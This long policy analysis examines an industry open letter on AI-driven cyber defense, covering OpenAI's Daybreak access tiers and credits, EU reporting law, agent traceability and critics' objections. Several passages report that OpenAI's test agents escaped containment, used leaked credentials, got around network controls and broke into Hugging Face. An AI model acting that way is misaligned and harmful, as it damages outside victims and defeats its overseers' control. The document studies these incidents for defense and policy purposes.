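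The White House bases its case on the scale of cybercrime and the skills of private companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the memorandum describes private companies as an underused resource. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* traces the idea to the March 2026 national cyber strategy, which promised to "unleash the private sector" against criminal networks. Police often cannot arrest a gang abroad, particularly when its host country protects it, but a company that already tracks the gang's servers could help shut them down.

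One danger is hitting the wrong target, because attackers often work through other people's machines. Wiping a hijacked hospital server, for example, would stop the hospital's work along with the attack. For days, Hugging Face did not know that the agents in its systems belonged to OpenAI. If it had struck back at the machines they came from, it might have damaged an innocent company. Government approval of each target reduces this danger but does not remove it, because officials may depend on the contractor's own evidence.

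Other objections concern the companies. An employee who breaks into a server abroad may violate that country's law even with Washington's permission, and the gang may retaliate against the company's customers. A contractor paid for each operation would also have a reason to find more targets. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) says the program raises new questions for participants. One expert told CyberScoop that the program was a "pretty big shift" in US policy.

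The program also may not reach the attackers in 2026's most prominent cases. It covers foreign criminal organizations, while US authorities blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft and suspected Iran of the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. It could be more useful against ransomware gangs, but a gang that uses AI agents to rebuild its servers might recover within days, so seizing its money would probably hurt it more than disabling its servers.

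The signatories do not mention the memorandum. Prosecution penalizes attackers more slowly, but it lets defendants challenge the evidence in court.

### What European law already requires

The European Union relies more on legal duties. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence*, Constantin (2026) points out that EU law already requires much of what the signatories request. The two most important laws apply to different organizations.

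The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. They must follow with a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. As adopted in 2024, the act delays its wider requirements, such as designing products securely and supplying security updates, until December 2027.

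The NIS2 directive covers the organizations that use such products to run important services, including energy, water, health care and digital infrastructure. Their boards must approve and oversee security measures, and the organizations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Constantin reported on the day of the letter that three states still had not done so.

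| What the signatories want | Duty in the EU | Position in the US, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who treat security as a priority | NIS2 makes boards approve and oversee security measures | Duties vary by sector and are weak for water utilities |
| Shared information about attacks | Manufacturers report exploited flaws, and operators report significant incidents, within 24 hours | Sharing is voluntary, with legal protection until 11 December |
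| Repair of the most dangerous flaws | Manufacturers must handle flaws and supply updates from December 2027 | Deadlines as short as three days, for federal agencies only |
| Safer new software | Products must meet security requirements from December 2027 | Mostly left to buyers and their contracts |

The United States passed its own compulsory reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but the law cannot take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule. Bureaucracy Times reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026.

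A legal duty avoids much of the letter's vagueness by specifying who must act and by when. It can also carry penalties. Signatories that ignore the letter risk only embarrassment, while a manufacturer that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

But legal duties can miss the organizations that most need help. NIS2 generally exempts organizations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, although a state can include one that is the only provider of an essential service. A European water utility with two operators could therefore be exempt. Neither law would fund new equipment for such a utility, so the signatories' request for funding would still matter in Europe.

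The 24-hour rule applies only once attackers are using a flaw, so it does not cover the thousands of flaws that AI models have found and maintainers have not yet fixed. It also leaves the authorities holding sensitive reports, some about unpatched flaws, which they must protect from intruders.

If the authorities published regular totals, researchers could nonetheless use the reports to see whether attackers were exploiting more flaws each quarter, a question the letter leaves open. Every manufacturer selling in the EU now has to report exploited flaws under the same rule, whereas security companies count attacks on their own customers by their own definitions. Reporting began two weeks after the letter, so there are no earlier totals for comparison, and the totals would not show which attackers had used AI.

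## What frontier AI companies are asked to do

Frontier AI companies control who can use their most capable models. The signatories ask them to give defenders access, help pay for it, train people, make AI agents traceable and share what they know about threats. OpenAI has published the most about how it vets defenders, so its Daybreak program best shows what the requests involve.

### How trusted access works

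An organization starts by filling out a form about its identity, its contact person and its planned security work. Under the program's terms, which OpenAI publishes with the form, the person applying must be authorized to sign for the organization and must then pass a government ID check.

Individuals go through a separate process. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes an ID check combined with a know-your-customer check, the kind banks run on new clients. By late November, applicants also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in. If OpenAI didn't require the key, a thief who stole an approved researcher's password could also use the less restricted model. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 September to get a key, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

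Approved applicants join one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer blocks on security work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, which can also develop exploits and help with authorized attacks on live systems.

The tiers differed widely on the most sensitive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in one comparison GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95% of requests, while Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Blue is meant for more routine work, where it may help much more, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work.

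One request was for a tool to get past a Mac's password store and read the browser's saved cookies. The model under Red agreed to help, and the one under Blue refused.

What each tier allows changes with each new model. In late November, OpenAI gave Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but kept standard safeguards on its flagship Astra and on the newer GPT-6.2 models. Users needed Red access to get fewer refusals on those models. GPT-6 Cyber required another approval, and organizations could reach it only from internet addresses OpenAI had listed in advance.

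Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's guide *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which predates the two tiers, also bars them from reselling access or passing it to customers. A contractor could test a water utility's network with permission but couldn't lend its account to the utility's staff. Vendors that build the models into their products have a separate arrangement.

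The terms leave much of the legal risk with the defender. An organization that breaks them must cover what OpenAI owes anyone harmed, without the usual limit on liability. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this are exempt, but a small nonprofit would be wise to have a lawyer read the form.

OpenAI monitors approved users in two ways. Automated systems can block a request immediately, and later reviews compare activity with intelligence about known attackers to find stolen or misused accounts. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can lower a user's limits, ask for a new identity check, move the user to a lower tier or remove access. The terms let it do so at its sole discretion and without a refund.

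### The access that disappeared on 19 August

On 19 August, members of OpenAI's user forum reported that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. One had received it on 11 August, and another had used it for more than a month. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf said the cause was a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users", who would need to verify their identity again. Several users said the new check rejected them, and two said it locked them out after three attempts.

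OpenAI explained more fully on a help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. "This was our error," it wrote. This explanation suggests that the faulty process had let people in without a proper check and that OpenAI deliberately removed their access once it found the fault, whereas the forum reply sounds more like they lost access by accident. Neither explanation identifies the fault or how many people lost access.

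OpenAI handled the removal badly, though removing people who had not passed a proper check would be defensible, since the program depends on those checks. OpenAI gave some users no warning, and on its help page it told them to reapply but also said that verification allowed no retries or appeals. By late November some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not overrule or explain a rejection.

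Checks can also produce different results at different companies. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a forum user who claimed to be a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic's vetting program had approved them instantly, while OpenAI's had refused them. One anonymous post doesn't show which company was right. But a researcher who loses access during an attack needs a person to review the case quickly, and neither the forum nor the help page offered that in August.

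### Wide access or narrow access?

In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations. OpenAI argued for wider access in its action plan that month. It wrote that attackers would not wait and criminals would use whatever models they could get, so limiting the best models to a handful of partners would mostly hold back defenders. It proposed stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

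The case for narrow access is that every new user is another chance for misuse or theft. The real rate is unknown, but suppose one approved organization in 1,000 misuses its access or has it stolen each year. With 50 organizations, that would happen about once in 20 years. With 2,000 it would happen twice a year, and with 50,000 about once a week. A developer can also watch 50 organizations more closely than 50,000.

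A model with fewer safeguards can also cause harm on its own. OpenAI warns of risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises users to keep these models away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. That advice would be hard for a town's IT department to follow, since OpenAI's own staff failed to contain their agents in July.

However, small defenders don't necessarily need their own access. In its plan, OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run a frontier model themselves, and proposes to reach them through security vendors, industry bodies and programs that CISA supports. One vetted company could serve a thousand utilities, so narrow access can still protect many people. The utilities would then depend on that company's prices and on how much attention it gave them. Direct access is more useful to open-source maintainers,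 who know their own code and have to test the fixes.

Restricting a model also becomes less useful over time. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up, and once attackers can download an equally good one, the restriction mostly hinders defenders. Developers could therefore announce in advance a date for loosening each model's limits, and keep the limits past that date only if tests show that open models have not caught up.

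### OpenAI's money, from $10 million to $1 billion

OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for its models when it began Trusted Access for Cyber in February. It added more levels of identity verification in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that by June more than 30 projects, including the programming languages Python and Go, had signed up for Patch the Planet, OpenAI's open-source work with Trail of Bits.

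According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI made three commitments alongside the letter. It would subsidize Daybreak for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure. It would let companies test their defenses with authorized partners and report weaknesses privately. It would also continue to publish security tools and findings, including its Defense Factory playbook. There are no public figures for how many companies have used the testing program.

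A week later, OpenAI put a figure on the first commitment. On 3 September its president, Greg Brockman, announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders to 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. OpenAI promised $1 billion, a hundred times the February sum, and wants defenders to use it within six months. The program is starting in the United States, where its priorities include water and power utilities, local governments and community banks.

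It isn't clear what the $1 billion includes. OpenAI counts training, technical support and partnerships toward it in one place but describes the whole sum as subsidized access in another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit for OpenAI's own products. The table assumes that all of it is credit and that OpenAI divides it equally.

| Shared among | Credit for each | Credit per month | Long test runs at $85 each |
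|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 organizations and workspaces already approved by September | $500,000 | $83,333 | 5,882 |
| Roughly 50,000 US community water systems, which supply homes all year | $20,000 | $3,333 | 235 |

The UK's AI Security Institute paid the $85 for a long run with Claude, so the last column is only a rough guide. OpenAI had not published a price for either Daybreak tier in August, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber* (2026).

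The split will be uneven. The 2,000 include security companies and defense organizations that can cover their own costs, and the water systems would have to share with everyone else on OpenAI's list. Still, $20,000 would be a lot for a small utility. If each of the 235 runs produced one finding and each finding took two hours to check, checking them all would take one person almost 12 weeks. A town with two water operators would run out of staff time before it used all its credit. Axios also noted that many of these organizations need more people who understand the physical systems.

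OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that independent open-source projects still did not know whether they would qualify.

### Why credits are not cash

A credit costs OpenAI less than its face value because the company pays only for the computing. If, for illustration, each dollar of credit used cost OpenAI 40 cents, the full $1 billion it offered would cost $400 million. If defenders used only half of the credit, it would cost $200 million.

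The credit is worth almost as much as cash to a software company that was about to pay for Daybreak, but much less to a utility that would have spent the money on something else. OpenAI also gains potential customers, since staff who spend six months learning its tools may want to keep them.

After the credits run out, the flaws that staff had fixed would stay fixed and people would keep what they had learned, but continuous testing would stop unless someone paid for it. A utility that used $20,000 in credits over six months would need $40,000 a year to continue at the same rate.

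OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced on 10 September that every verified government entity in the United States, including local and tribal governments, would be approved for Daybreak Blue at half price until the end of 2028. The discount does not apply to Red. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, negotiated the wider deal and says there is no minimum order. A city-owned utility could therefore continue for $20,000 a year, while a private one would presumably pay the full $40,000.

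In early December, halfway through the six months, OpenAI did not appear to have published how much credit defenders had used, how many defenders had received it or what they had fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page still advertised "$1 billion in Daybreak credits" in October, but that figure doesn't show how much was left.

### The MS-ISAC pilot and Ukraine

The pilot with MS-ISAC addresses the skills shortage more directly. It combines Daybreak access with guided training and practical help for an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. They learn to check whether findings are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the repairs.

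Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had not said how large the first group was. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the pilot could grow to serve MS-ISAC's thousands of members. No results seem to have appeared by December.

OpenAI has also held meetings for utilities. Participants at the second, in early September, came from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and their organizations together served more than half the US population. Help Net Security pointed out that this figure measures how many people the attending utilities serve, not how many Daybreak protects.

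On 23 September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecoms. The Ministry of Digital Transformation will work with OpenAI to give teams tools for finding flaws and testing fixes.

*OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that Ukraine's access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released the newer GPT-6 Astra. The offer extends Daybreak's help to a partner country within weeks, as OpenAI had promised, but it is unclear whether the access counts toward the billion.

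Stan also reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. OpenAI says all the vulnerabilities have since been fixed. This is one of the few completed results from a public body.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic began with narrower access than OpenAI but has published more about what happened to the flaws its models found. When it announced Project Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in credits, plus $4 million in cash donations to open-source security organizations, which can pay for maintainers' time. Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners, so they receive help from Anthropic and are also among the companies that the signatories ask to provide such help.

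| Company | Access for defenders | Money | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak, with 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September | $10 million in credits in February, then $1 billion in subsidized access and support | Examples of flaws found and figures from its own security sprint, but no totals for the billion |
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing for selected organizations, and a vetting program that also accepts individual researchers | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | 5,087 flaws reported to open-source maintainers and 629 known to be patched by 2 November |
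| Google | CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs open-source code | No comparable pledge tied to the letter | 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects by October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Security assessments and training for rural hospitals, and sponsorship of a course for water utilities | Free services, with no total value given | More than 550 hospitals enrolled; 43 utilities finished the course |

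These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's are the most useful for judging repairs because they include both the number of flaws reported and the number patched. Microsoft's show how many small organizations took part, and a utility or hospital would want the same figure for OpenAI's program.

OpenAI has mostly published examples. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs website code, and Google fixed the more serious one. OpenAI also found over 400 vulnerabilities that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the core of a popular operating system. In August it was still working with others to disclose and fix them, and it didn't say how many had been fixed.

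Neither Glasswing nor any of the Google or Microsoft programs in the table began in response to the letter. OpenAI's billion dollars is the clearest new commitment from any of the four companies. According to CPO Magazine, John Strand also wanted AI developers to back up their words by helping to defend others against the AI they had created. OpenAI has partly done this, mostly with credit rather than cash.

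### What would make an agent traceable?

An agent often works through a person's or company's ordinary account. A victim's logs may then show a valid login and an internet address but not whose agent it was, or even that it was an agent.

To make an agent traceable, the organization running it would give it its own credential and record who started it. The agent would digitally sign its requests so that other systems could check them. If it started other agents, their credentials would have to link back to the original. Both the organization and the receiving system would keep logs that the agent could not change, and the organization would need a contact who could identify the responsible person and stop the agent quickly.

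Signing requests works well for an agent that stays within its rules. But OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials in July, and they would almost certainly not have signed their requests while breaking in. It is safer for the operator's network to add the signature, so that signing doesn't depend on the agent. An agent that gets around the network's controls, as OpenAI's did, could still send unsigned requests.

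OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. If it had kept a searchable record of every outside system its agents contacted, it might have found that evidence within hours.

Some parts of such a system already exist. OpenAI's terms link Daybreak access to an approved organization, its keys and specific users, so the company should be able to trace a request to an account holder, but the victim of an attack cannot do so without OpenAI's help. ChatGPT's web-browsing agent also signs its requests, so a website can confirm that they come from OpenAI but cannot tell which user sent them.

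The Linux Foundation will govern TRACE, an open standard for "runtime attestation", according to a SecurityWeek headline. Attestation generally means signed evidence of what software is running on a machine. It could help a company check that an agent is the version its operator approved, but the company would still need to know who was responsible for the agent. By December there was no sign that the signatories had agreed on a common system.

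Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines will not register it, so an identity system can make their agents look suspicious but cannot be used to identify the people behind them. Traceability could also expose ordinary users, because a full record of an agent's actions reveals a lot about the person it worked for. Operators could reduce that risk by keeping names in their own records and disclosing them only after an incident.

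### Sharing threat assessments

A useful threat assessment would explain what a model can do, how the developer tested it, how soon attackers might have something similar and what defenders should fix first. Developers could share the sensitive parts privately and publish the rest.

The July incidents show why prompt warnings matter. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public admission in July. If OpenAI had warned other developers in May, when its staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission, Anthropic might have found its earliest incidents about two months sooner.

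Companies have reasons to keep such problems quiet, since warning a rival can damage their own reputation or attract a lawsuit. OpenAI's April plan proposed sharing information about misuse and emerging threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum has called for stronger channels between companies and governments, arguing that the latest models' abilities should not have surprised anyone.

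The plan focused on attackers who misuse models. The July incidents suggest that developers also need to warn each other about failures in their own tests, including near misses that harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI wanted the government to lead a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share information about threats and coordinate urgent protections. No such hub appeared to be operating by December.

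## How the letter was received

Few commenters doubted that AI-enabled attacks would grow. The debate was more about who should pay for the defense and whether OpenAI had the standing to call for it.

### Who responded and who stayed silent

Sam Altman called the moment critical for AI cybersecurity and said little time was left to act, according to 张静 (2026), in *OpenAI发布网络防御集体行动公开信，百家机构签署*, a report from the Chinese news site The Paper. Smaller signatories gave fuller reasons. Sreekanti (2026), in *Collective Cyber Defense*, wrote that Prophet Security signed partly because the letter's "commitments" ask something specific of companies that build AI agents, including his own. The letter itself contains only requests.

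Tony UcedaVélez, who runs the security company VerSprite, had more reservations. VerSprite is not among the 128 names on an early version of OpenAI's list, so it may have joined later. In *The AI Security Letter*, he calls the open letter "timely, and worth signing" but finds little new in it. He complains that 18 months of AI security tools have given engineers a lot of noise and little to act on, while most organizations still don't know what is running on their own systems. He sees good uses for AI, such as comparing employees' permissions with company records far more often than the usual quarterly manual check.

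Alger collected comments from seven people at six technology companies, none of them among the 128 signatories. None of the seven disputed the warning. Two of them, Diana Kelley and John Gallagher, had also emailed SiliconANGLE nearly the same comments they gave Alger. A criticism that appeared in several outlets may therefore have come from one person.

The commentators disagreed about whether AI makes unskilled attackers dangerous. UcedaVélez thinks it only multiplies the skill and intent an attacker already has. Chris Hughes of Noma Security told Alger that open models would soon let nearly everyone hack with AI. The US agencies behind the August advisory on Siemens controllers are closer to Hughes's view. They believe AI is sharply reducing the skill attackers need, though they gave no figures. The Hugging Face breach also supports his view, because no person directed the agents. But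 those agents ran partly on a model that was not available to the public, so Hughes may be right that this will happen but wrong about how soon.

Press coverage was mostly neutral, though Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, noted the Trump administration's cuts at CISA right after reporting the letter's request for public money. In China, 吕 saw a growing consensus in the technology industry that AI risks are urgent, citing the letter, the summer's incidents and recent warnings from Bill Gates. There was much less agreement on the remedy. Gates wanted taxes on AI use and an international regulator for models that can design biological molecules, neither of which the signatories asked for.

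No government appears to have replied publicly to the letter by early December, although one of its four lists is addressed to governments. Officials may have seen no need, since the Five Eyes agencies had issued their own warning in June. A public endorsement would also have raised questions about money. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the letter.

AI safety researchers said a lot about the July breach but seem to have published little about the letter. Open-source maintainers were also quiet. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin, lists the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the Python Software Foundation and curl among the projects and organizations that did not sign. The signatories mention maintainers once, when they say AI companies should share tools and threat assessments with them. They do not specifically ask anyone to pay maintainers.

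### The signatories bind themselves to nothing

Axios raised this objection on the day the letter came out. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the company Xcape, took it further in CPO Magazine. He said that if the signatories believed AI had created an urgent new risk, he would expect them to put in "substantial skin in the game" before asking taxpayers to fund more security products.

OpenAI has the best answer to this criticism, because it promised $1 billion in subsidized access a week after the letter and had already been helping defenders on a smaller scale. But that promise binds only OpenAI, and the banks and software companies that signed the letter have no figure to meet.

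The advice can be right even without commitments from the signatories. A hospital should replace a leaked password whether or not the person recommending it has promised anything. But the lack of commitments makes the warning less convincing, because signing a letter takes little effort and is weak evidence of how strongly a company believes the forecast. OpenAI's internal security sprint is better evidence. If the other signatories had published what they changed in their security budgets, outsiders could have judged how seriously each of them took the threat.

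### They sell what they recommend

Gallagher, the Viakoo vice president who also objected that repairs to industrial systems are too slow, said that a company invites a cynical reading when it releases more capable models while warning of imminent disaster, "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". SiliconANGLE appears to have published this criticism first, on 27 August, from his email.

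Alger printed Gallagher's full comment the next day. It is harsher about OpenAI's motives than the short version. Gallagher wrote that the letter's purpose seemed to be "self-serving PR" and perhaps an attempt to shift liability to the organizations about to come under attack. But he also called the technical premise sound, and right after the arsonist line, he wrote that urgent action was still needed.

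Ottenheimer points out that the signatories ask governments to fund defense and to speed up trusted access programs, which the AI companies run. In his view, the letter would have defenders get AI through these companies when they need tools they control themselves. Some signatories also have a stake in the programs. In the post explaining why SpecterOps signed, Frank endorsed wider access and disclosed that SpecterOps takes part in OpenAI's partner program.

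Altman had himself made a similar accusation against Anthropic. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he made it on a podcast after the company described how well its model could hack. By August he was leading a warning of his own, which Anthropic signed. This looks opportunistic, but he also had a good reason to change his mind in the meantime. After the Hugging Face breach, Brockman conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

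Many of the critics also have commercial interests. Gallagher recommends automated repair, which is his company's field. Kelley, whose company secures AI agents, advised organizations to watch their agents more closely. Nearly everyone who understands the subject has something to sell, so that alone should not disqualify their advice.

On the basics, the letter's advice matches that of people with nothing to sell. Before the public pays for AI, McFarlane wants utilities to take PLCs off the public internet, secure remote access, separate networks, keep backups and put someone in charge of security. CISA has given water systems much the same advice since 2024, and AI companies earn little from any of it. The signatories also recommend cheaper models for broad coverage, which would save customers money.

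The case for giving small organizations AI-powered defense has less independent support. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that models can find and exploit flaws, but not that a utility with two operators becomes safer by using them. Commercial interest matters more here, so buyers have reason to ask for results from comparable customers. Hughes noted that many signatories gain when security spending rises, and argues that companies won't put security ahead of speed and revenue without market and regulatory incentives, which an open letter cannot supply.

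Ottenheimer proposes an alternative called Wirken, an open-source gateway released in February 2026. The gateway sits between an AI agent and the models it uses, so the operator chooses the model, holds the passwords and keeps the logs. This would reduce dependence on one supplier and make an agent's actions easier to trace. But Wirken doesn't include a model, so a utility would still have to rent one from an AI company or run a weaker open one itself. Ottenheimer writes that a water utility could run Wirken today without a license fee. That is probably true of the fee, but someone would have to maintain the gateway, and at many utilities staff time is scarcer than money.

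His complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. The insurance firms Zurich and Marsh signed the letter, and he notes that insurers hold data on losses from cyberattacks. Other signatories have suffered serious breaches, including F5, which disclosed in October 2025 that a state-backed intruder had taken source code for one of its products. The letter includes no data from any of them. Readers can look past a seller's motives if they can see its evidence, so publishing some of this data would have strengthened the warning more than another hundred signatures would have.

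### Their own models broke into other companies

AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) called the letter "tone-deaf" because AI companies were asking the public to help solve a problem the companies had created. Jake Williams, who teaches at the security research firm IANS, made the point more carefully in CPO Magazine. He accepted that AI was changing security but thought the laboratories were changing the story from "we screwed up" to "there's nothing that can be done".

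Williams is right about the first half of that description, because the letter never mentions the incidents. The second half doesn't fit the letter. The signatories write that decisive action could leave the digital world much more secure than before, which is closer to overconfidence than to fatalism. Most of them also don't build frontier models and had nothing to do with the break-ins.

OpenAI has been more open elsewhere. In his August post, Brockman described the breach, admitted the misjudgment and explained how OpenAI was strengthening its own defenses. Its models now check code changes, look for paths an attacker could use, and sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. He also said other companies sold suitable tools.

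Most of this objection concerns motive and fairness, since a company can give good advice about a danger it helped create, but part of it concerns the advice itself. The signatories ask AI companies to make agents traceable and share good monitoring practices. They do not ask them to keep hacking tests cut off from the internet, which would have been the most direct lesson of July. CPO Magazine judged that better safeguards and monitoring by the developers and their testing partners could have contained all of the summer's incidents.

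The letter also does not address whether the breach crossed OpenAI's own risk limits. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, asked why the breach did not count as "Critical", the level above "high" on OpenAI's scale. The "Critical" threshold refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach met it. Wildeford wanted OpenAI to explain how the threshold works. A public explanation would be a good example of the "credible threat assessments" that the signatories want AI companies to share.

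### The planned European investigations

The European Commission may press OpenAI and Anthropic harder about the break-ins than their fellow signatories did. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the Commission's inquiries. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, says that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

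*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

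The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. But the act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. The act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

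The exemption may fit OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun supplying to approved partners before the breach. The timing could also cause a dispute, because the break-ins happened between April and July and the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

An investigation would examine the companies' conduct, and even a large fine would not make their advice to hospitals wrong. The investigation could still help defenders. The AI Office has already decided that voluntary disclosure was not enough, and a formal case might reveal details of the companies' containment and monitoring that other developers could learn from.

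### The letter does not mention slowing development

Calls to slow AI were common by late August. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew demands for curbs. According to The Irish Times, some AI laboratories had asked governments to regulate them to slow the pace of development, so that models would not become too capable for the companies to control. The August signatories expect attacks to grow as models improve, but they treat that improvement as a given.

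According to 张静, more than 1,100 people working in AI signed a July letter calling for ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace for the whole frontier. They did not ask governments or companies to slow down or pause, but wanted that to be possible if it became necessary.

| | July letter on pace | August letter on cyber defense |
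|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 1,100 AI workers | More than 100 organizations at first |
| Main request | Tools that would make it possible to slow the whole frontier | More work, money and AI for defense |
| View of slowing down | Wants the option, without asking for a slowdown now | Does not mention it |

Someone could reasonably support both letters. The July signatories offer nothing to a hospital that has to defend itself this month, and the August signatories have no plan for what to do if defenders cannot keep up.

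Some security specialists think slowing down would be the wrong response. Aviv Nahum, head of Above Security, told Alger that defenders must assume attackers will have very capable AI and design for that, because keeping it from them is unlikely to work for long. Schneier (2026) wrote *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* about the July breach, not the letter, but his argument also applies here. He warns that blocking models' abilities also blocks security research, and that newer models will attack software written by older ones, so defenders need the most capable models. He adds that any regulation would have to be global.

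Whether a slowdown would help defenders depends largely on who slows down. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. If every developer worked at half speed, open models would take eight to 14 months to match a given closed model, and defenders would have twice as long to install fixes. If closed-model companies alone stopped for three months, their lead over the next generation of open models would shrink to between one and four months.

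This is a good argument against a pause by one company, or by the American companies alone, but a much weaker one against the July letter, whose signatories want a way to set the pace for everyone. The August signatories could have endorsed that without asking anyone to stop, and it would have served their aim of giving defenders more time. The objection is therefore that the tasks in the August letter may all be worth doing and still not be enough. Slower progress wouldn't fix anything by itself, though, and attackers would keep the open models they had already downloaded.

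## What became of earlier voluntary pledges

Technology companies have made public security pledges before, and three are old enough to have a track record. Companies promised in the 2018 Cybersecurity Tech Accord to protect customers from attacks. AI developers made commitments to the White House in 2023, and software makers promised CISA in 2024 that they would build safer products. Unlike the signatories of the August letter, these companies all promised to do something themselves.

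### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2018

On 17 April 2018, 34 technology and security companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which Microsoft had launched. They promised to defend all customers whatever the motive for an attack, to refuse to help governments attack innocent citizens, to give users better security tools, and to cooperate on sharing threat information and disclosing flaws. SecurityWeek's article *Cybersecurity Tech Accord* criticized the companies for defining no deliverables. The companies also set no deadline and took on no duty to report. One anonymous security executive saw value only in the promise to cooperate, because most existing groups for sharing threat information brought together companies from a single sector.

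Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was fair to judge the companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord "by what we do in the months and years ahead". Eight years later, the group reviews itself, and nobody outside it appears to have published such a judgment. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2020) reported that it had grown to 144 signatories and offered this growth as proof of its importance, but the growth does not show that any of them kept their promises.

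Since 2023 the group has also published a yearly "thermometer" of conflict online. It set the first reading at 100 degrees and the 2024 reading at 101, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2025). The readings mostly reflect what governments and other attackers do, so they would rise if governments launched more attacks, even if every member kept its promises.

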